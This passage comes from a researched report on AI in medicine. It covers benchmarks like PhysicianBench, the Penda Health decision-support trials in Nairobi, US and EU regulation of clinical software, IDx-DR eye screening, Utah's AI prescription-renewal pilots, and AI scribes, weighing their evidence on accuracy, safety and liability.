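Past records can show whether an agent chose the same treatment as the doctors, but not what would have happened under a different one. Suppose the doctors gave a man with diabetes drug A, and his kidneys got worse. If an agent picks drug B, the record can't show whether that drug would have saved his kidneys or harmed him sooner. PhysicianBench avoids this problem by stopping once the agent has placed its orders, before the patient would respond to treatment.

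A simulated patient can respond, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. In AgentClinic, one language model plays the doctor, another plays the patient, and a third supplies test results. Liu and colleagues report that models' diagnostic accuracy in AgentClinic can fall to a tenth of what they achieve when they get all the information at the start. Much of a doctor's skill is deciding what to ask, which most tests of medical answers don't measure.

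### Doctors on the same cases

Wu and colleagues also gave their cases to 101 practising general physicians in the United States. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any tools they liked. Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, and the difference was larger when comparing those who used it with those who didn't. But physicians with AI help scored below leading models working alone.

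When physicians used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included every suggestion it made, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's own. The physicians and the AI made different mistakes, so each could have covered some of the other's gaps.

The comparison may be unfair to the doctors. Eight language models proposed the actions that the marker looks for, which could favour answers from models. Physicians writing to a colleague may also not spell out counselling and follow-up, although the instructions asked for them. The study is better evidence that doctors overlook useful steps than that an AI system would be safer on its own.

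### The Penda Health study

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, and treat patients without a doctor present. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician can ignore, and red for a serious concern the clinician must acknowledge. It never orders anything itself, so it is a checker, not an agent.

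*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in early 2025 to clinicians with and without the tool. Half of the clinicians in each clinic were chosen at random to have it. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the first two.

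| Kind of error | Fewer errors with AI | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 | 57% | 49% |

The raters found a significant error in the treatment of more than half of the patients whose clinicians had no AI. That figure depends heavily on the rater. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would by chance.

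The study has other weaknesses. Raters saw the notes but not the patients, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and chose the raters. Consultations also took longer with the tool, typically 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

Installing the tool was not enough to get these results. Because clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, a change that could be due to chance. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from over a third to 20%, while it stayed at 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts.

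Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 40% of patients.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of whether patients benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, then enrolled 9,691 of their patients from April to July 2025. An expert panel judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

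Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, presumably because patients in the AI group were more often at clinics with higher failure rates. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reports the adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, though the raw counts show no decrease.

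The trial rules out a large benefit or a large harm, but a modest effect in either direction is possible. Treatment rarely fails in primary care. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The documented quality of care improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. This time, consultations lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the AI cost four cents per patient.

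A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. But clinicians followed the advice completely in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel thought their response was justified in just 28%. This suggests the tool's benefit depended as much on whether busy clinicians acted on an alert as on how good the alert was. GPT-4o is an old model, and OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that scores on HealthBench doubled between GPT-4o and o3. A newer model would probably give better advice, but clinicians could still ignore it.

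### How often the clinician and the AI were wrong

An earlier audit at Penda gives error rates for both on the same patients. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get the system's advice.

| | Records |
|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 (37%) |
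| of which severe or life-threatening | 137 (9%) |
| Harmful recommendation from the AI | 115 (7.8%) |
| of which a major concern | 37 (2.5%) |

The AI's rate is about a fifth of the clinicians', but the clinicians had to question and examine the patients and write a first draft, while the AI reviewed the draft. If the AI had seen the patients alone, it would have had to collect the facts itself, and AgentClinic suggests that accuracy falls most at that step.

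The AI also made errors that a person would rarely make. It read "FGC" as female genital cutting when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Clinicians fully or partly adopted the AI's harmful recommendation in 67 of the 115 cases. The AI's advice reduced the risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 cases, about a fifth of the notes with a safety concern. So clinicians were more likely to follow bad advice than to use good advice to correct their mistakes, although the good effects outnumbered the bad ones. Follow-up reviews found no patients hurt by the harmful recommendations.

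### Why task length is a poor guide to risk in medicine

The success and error rates above don't convert directly into a time horizon. PhysicianBench measures the length of its tasks in tool calls, not in the time a doctor would need. If we guess that a doctor needs half an hour for a typical task, the rough method from the section on computer use gives GPT-5.5 a 50% horizon of about 25 minutes. A guess of two hours would give 100 minutes, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the guess.

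A measured time horizon would still be a poor guide to danger, because an error in a short task can be more harmful than one in a long task. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Deciding to listen to a baby's chest takes seconds, but missing the defect could have killed him. An insurance appeal may take two hours to write, but if it contains a mistake, somebody can usually send a corrected one.

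Medical decisions are also repeated many times, which METR's time horizon doesn't account for. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task. Suppose an agent decides whether a patient's heart needs checking and is wrong once in a thousand times. By METR's measure it is extremely reliable at a very short task, but if it made this decision at each of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, it would make 400 mistakes.

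Errors in short decisions also add up within a single visit. If an 11-minute consultation involves 20 decisions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of visits contain at least one mistake. Most of those mistakes will be harmless. To estimate how many will cause harm, a hospital needs to know the error rate for each kind of decision, how severe the errors are, and how often somebody catches them before they reach the patient.

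## When may an AI system act in medicine without a clinician?

In the United States, an AI system may make a medical decision by itself if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised it for that decision. In 2026 Utah opened a second route by suspending its licensing laws for a few companies, though it is unsettled whether they also need the FDA's permission. Systems on either route do one narrow job, such as screening for an eye disease or renewing a prescription. Most other medical AI, including the note-taking software that has spread fastest, leaves decisions to a clinician.

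### Software that advises and software that decides

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software that helps clinicians make decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Two law firms' summaries, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), describe the test. Software escapes the device rules only if it meets four conditions:

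- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so needn't rely mainly on the software.

For the man with diabetes and failing kidneys in the previous section, a program can meet all four conditions if it suggests a drug to his doctor and shows the kidney results and guideline behind the suggestion. A program that sends the order straight to the pharmacy does not meet them, because no professional reviews the order. Software that advises patients directly is also generally a device, according to the CITI Program, a training organisation.

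On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its 2022 interpretation of these conditions. It will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026) note that the FDA didn't ask for public comment and that the new version never mentions AI, although the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI. The next day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

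The fourth condition concerns what the software is for, not how clinicians use it, so a maker can satisfy it by displaying reasons and sources. Yet doctors often accept wrong advice that comes with a plausible source. The problem is worse for long tasks, because a doctor can check the basis for one drug suggestion in a minute but can't see what an agent overlooked in a long search through a patient's record.

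The European Union has no equivalent exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent assessor before sale, even if a doctor makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act adds duties for such devices, including human oversight, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The existing device rules apply in the meantime.

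Under the AI Act, human oversight means that a person can monitor and override the system, and a clinician need not approve each decision. European regulators have accepted at least one autonomous system. Since 2022, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had approval to report chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal.

### One question about a photograph: IDx-DR

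IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 it became the first device that the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes with a specified camera. The software then prompts staff to retake poor pictures, refers the patient to an eye specialist, or recommends another screening in 12 months. The FDA limited its use to adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

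Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published the trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites and had full results for 819. A specialist reading centre judged each person's eyes from more detailed photographs and scans. The researchers had fixed the thresholds in advance:

| Measure | Threshold | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
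| Sensitivity: share of people with the disease whom it detects | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity: share of people without it whom it clears | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% threshold, so the true sensitivity might be slightly lower. The system could give a result for 96.1% of participants.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, and 100 of them have retinopathy. At these rates the system finds 87 of the 100, misses 13, and sends 84 people without retinopathy to a specialist. An agent that was wrong this often about drug doses would be dangerous. A screening error usually does less harm, because retinopathy tends to develop slowly, a missed patient should be screened again in a year, and a false alarm leads to an extra eye appointment. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so for them the alternative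 is no screening.

Digital Diagnostics, which makes the system, accepts liability for its errors when clinics use it as instructed. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should accept this liability and carry insurance. The doctor still has to use the system on the right patients and follow up on the results.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

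In January 2026, Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, launched an AI system in Utah that renews existing prescriptions. State law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to waive rules temporarily for companies testing AI. The office and Doctronic signed a 12-month contract in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to 12 more months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026).

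A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the photograph against Surescripts, a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It either sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician.

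Physician review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that only 10% of cases are checked in phase two, which would be a much weaker check than the contract requires. Seven months after launch, the programme was still in phase one.

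The drug list has about 190 common drugs and no injections, but it includes blood thinners such as apixaban, whose dose can depend on kidney function, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms in people with some heart conditions. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

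The state published results from the first five months in May. For every 100 requests, they come to roughly this:

- The system recommended renewal in 72. The reviewing physician agreed in about 65 of these and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in about seven. A second physician then reviewed those seven and accepted most of them, which left about two that neither physician accepted.
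- The system passed the other 28 to a physician, who found the referral appropriate in about 19 and overcautious in about nine.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as with one another. But before the launch, Doctronic claimed more than 99% agreement with doctors, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). That figure matches Doctronic's own study of a different task, treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. The drop to 91% agreement shows why a new use needs its own test.

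Agreement is also a limited measure of safety because the physicians judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask a woman on the contraceptive pill about her new migraines, the reviewer might have seen nothing wrong. The physicians work for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found weaknesses, but the state judged that typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

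The sample is also small. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients with one request each, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among 1,250 patients, it could be as high as 0.24%, or 240 in every 100,000 renewals. Phase three would add little protection against rare errors. If the system issued 1,000 renewals a month and one was harmful, a 5–10% sample would include a harmful one about once every 10 to 20 months.

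### The doctors' objections

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of it only after it went live. Its members argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated drug for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a physician was reviewing every decision, and that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. But physicians approve every renewal in advance only in phase one, and the board is mainly worried about what happens after that.

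The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine specialists and students, argued in June that agreement rates alone can't establish safety. It opposes renewals without a physician's review until independent evidence supports them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also rejected the idea that renewals are low-risk paperwork.

Doctronic's best counterargument, made in its proposal, is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. If so, a system that asks eight sets of questions could check patients more thoroughly than current practice does. Only a comparison of patients' health with and without the system could settle this, but the contract's measures are mostly rates of approval, agreement and satisfaction.

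Responsibility for mistakes is less clear than with IDx-DR. Under the contract, injured patients can sue Doctronic, and the company must cover the state's losses. Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance for the AI system. Each renewal also names a prescriber, and the state agreed not to discipline prescribers for relying on the system if they never dealt with the patient. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, thinks the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state's later slides list changes to the terms to clarify liability. Patients' own doctors can't opt out, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), so a doctor may be unable to control who renews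 a drug they prescribed.

Federal law is unsettled too. According to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Doctronic's executives regard the service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Under the FDA's conditions, the system looks like a device because no professional would review a typical renewal in phase three. But the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

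### What a fixed task makes possible

General agents face a different kind of test. PhysicianBench, the test of work in patient records from the previous section, covers many kinds of decision with a few cases of each:

| | IDx-DR | Doctronic in Utah | GPT-5.5 on PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One question about retinal photographs | Renew a listed drug or refer the patient | 100 consultations in 21 specialties |
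| Standard | Specialists reading better images | Company physicians reading what the system gathered | 670 checks |
| Pass mark set in advance | 85% and 82.5% | Measures named, no numbers | None |
| Result | 87.2% and 90.7% | 91% agreement on renewals | 46% of tasks completed |

The IDx-DR trial tested the same decision in all 819 participants, which was enough to estimate the system's error rates to within a few percentage points. PhysicianBench has about five cases per specialty, too few for a hospital to learn how often an agent mishandles, say, a potassium order. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1% in each of 21 specialties, an agent would need to complete about 6,300 cases without an error. It would need more to show this for each kind of decision within a specialty.

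A fixed task also makes the effects of an error easier to predict and plan for, for example by recalling patients after 12 months in case retinopathy was missed. The evidence stays valid as long as the product stays the same. If a company replaces the model inside a general agent, much of the old evidence no longer applies. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool significantly after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

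Doctronic falls between the two. Its conversation with the patient is open-ended, but it can end in only two actions, one of which is to bring in a physician. Utah has since approved a narrower system from Nolla Health, which began writing initial prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels on 5 October 2026. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and then at least 10% each month. Nolla met with the licensing board before the system was approved, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Nolla's review phases are smaller than Doctronic's, although its drugs are safer.

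### AI note-taking

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It is one of the fastest-spreading AI tools in medicine, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Every visit produces the same kind of document. The clinician was in the room, so they can compare the draft with their memory of the visit, and the note takes effect only when they sign it. Checking the draft therefore takes far less effort than checking a memo on a file the reader has never opened.

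The measured time savings from AI scribes are modest. In a randomized trial of 238 physicians at UCLA, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, those using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than those without a scribe, while Microsoft's DAX made no significant difference. Physicians in both scribe groups used the software in only about a third of their visits, which probably diluted the effect. A smaller randomized trial at the University of Wisconsin, with 66 clinicians, found that scribes reduced burnout. The Permanente Medical Group in California reported saving about 15,800 hours over about 2.5 million visits, or about 22 seconds a visit. Doctors may value scribes more for letting them look at the patient than for saving time.

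Scribes also make mistakes, and physicians in the UCLA trial reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper, which at least one company has used to build a medical scribe. About 1% of its transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful. Many of the people recorded had a language disorder, and the software has changed since, so the rate may not apply to an ordinary consultation. Omissions, such as a symptom the patient mentioned in passing, are harder to notice than invented sentences. Later readers of the record, including other AI agents, will take the note as fact.

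Insurers and regulators worry that AI scribes raise bills by documenting more diagnoses and more complex care. A more complete note can justify a higher charge, so a clinic may profit from a scribe even if it saves no time.

### Administrative and clinical agents

Surveys of adoption mostly count any use of AI, and their sponsors have an interest in the results. The AMA's survey found that 66% of physicians used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% in 2023, but that includes doctors who only summarise articles or draft letters. Menlo Ventures, which invests in AI companies, reported in 2025 that 22% of American healthcare organisations had begun using a specialised medical AI tool. Neither figure measures the use of agents that complete whole tasks. In early 2026, medicine accounted for about 1% of the actions taken by Anthropic's agents, so such agents were still rare in medicine if its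 data are typical.

Insurance paperwork looks like the easiest place to start, because a person can usually correct a bad form. But the best agent in the hospital paperwork test completed only 36% of its tasks, partly because it had to work through insurers' websites. A federal rule requires many insurers, including private Medicare plans, to offer a direct software connection for prior authorization from January 2027, though not for drugs. That should reduce the need to use those websites.

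Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary on the basis of AI alone. A licensed professional must make that decision, but an insurer can still let software approve requests. Doctronic's contract similarly lets its system grant a renewal alone, while doubtful cases go to a physician. These rules protect patients from losing care, but not from receiving a drug they should have stopped.

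Clinical agents that act alone remain experiments. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two pilots that Utah announced in October 2026 in addition to Nolla. August AI will renew long-term prescriptions for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises. In both pilots, licensed professionals review the output first. The state also had about 40 more proposals to evaluate.

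### Reliability, payment, records and liability

Proven accuracy hasn't been enough to bring IDx-DR into wide use. It had FDA authorisation from 2018 and a billing code from 2021, and its maker accepted liability. Yet a study by Kevin Wu and colleagues in *NEJM AI* found only about 15,000 US insurance claims for this kind of eye screening up to mid-2023, although more than 30 million people in the US have diabetes. A clinic has to buy the camera, train staff and fit the test into a visit, and the payment must cover all of that.

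Doctronic and Nolla avoid much of this by selling directly to patients. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, against $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. But selling directly also means working without the patient's full record. Doctronic has only the pharmacy database and what the patient tells it, while a falling kidney function result may appear only in the family doctor's system. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to such records, and Utah officials' later slides list better record access among the pilot's improvements. Until that access works, even a more accurate model would make some wrong renewals.

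For agents that handle whole clinical tasks, reliability is the larger obstacle. An agent that completes 46% of tasks would need a physician to supervise it even if every insurer paid for its work and it had access to every record system. Low reliability also makes liability harder to settle. An insurer that covers IDx-DR can estimate how many cases the system will miss and what a missed case costs, but nobody yet has such estimates for an agent that may order any drug for any patient.
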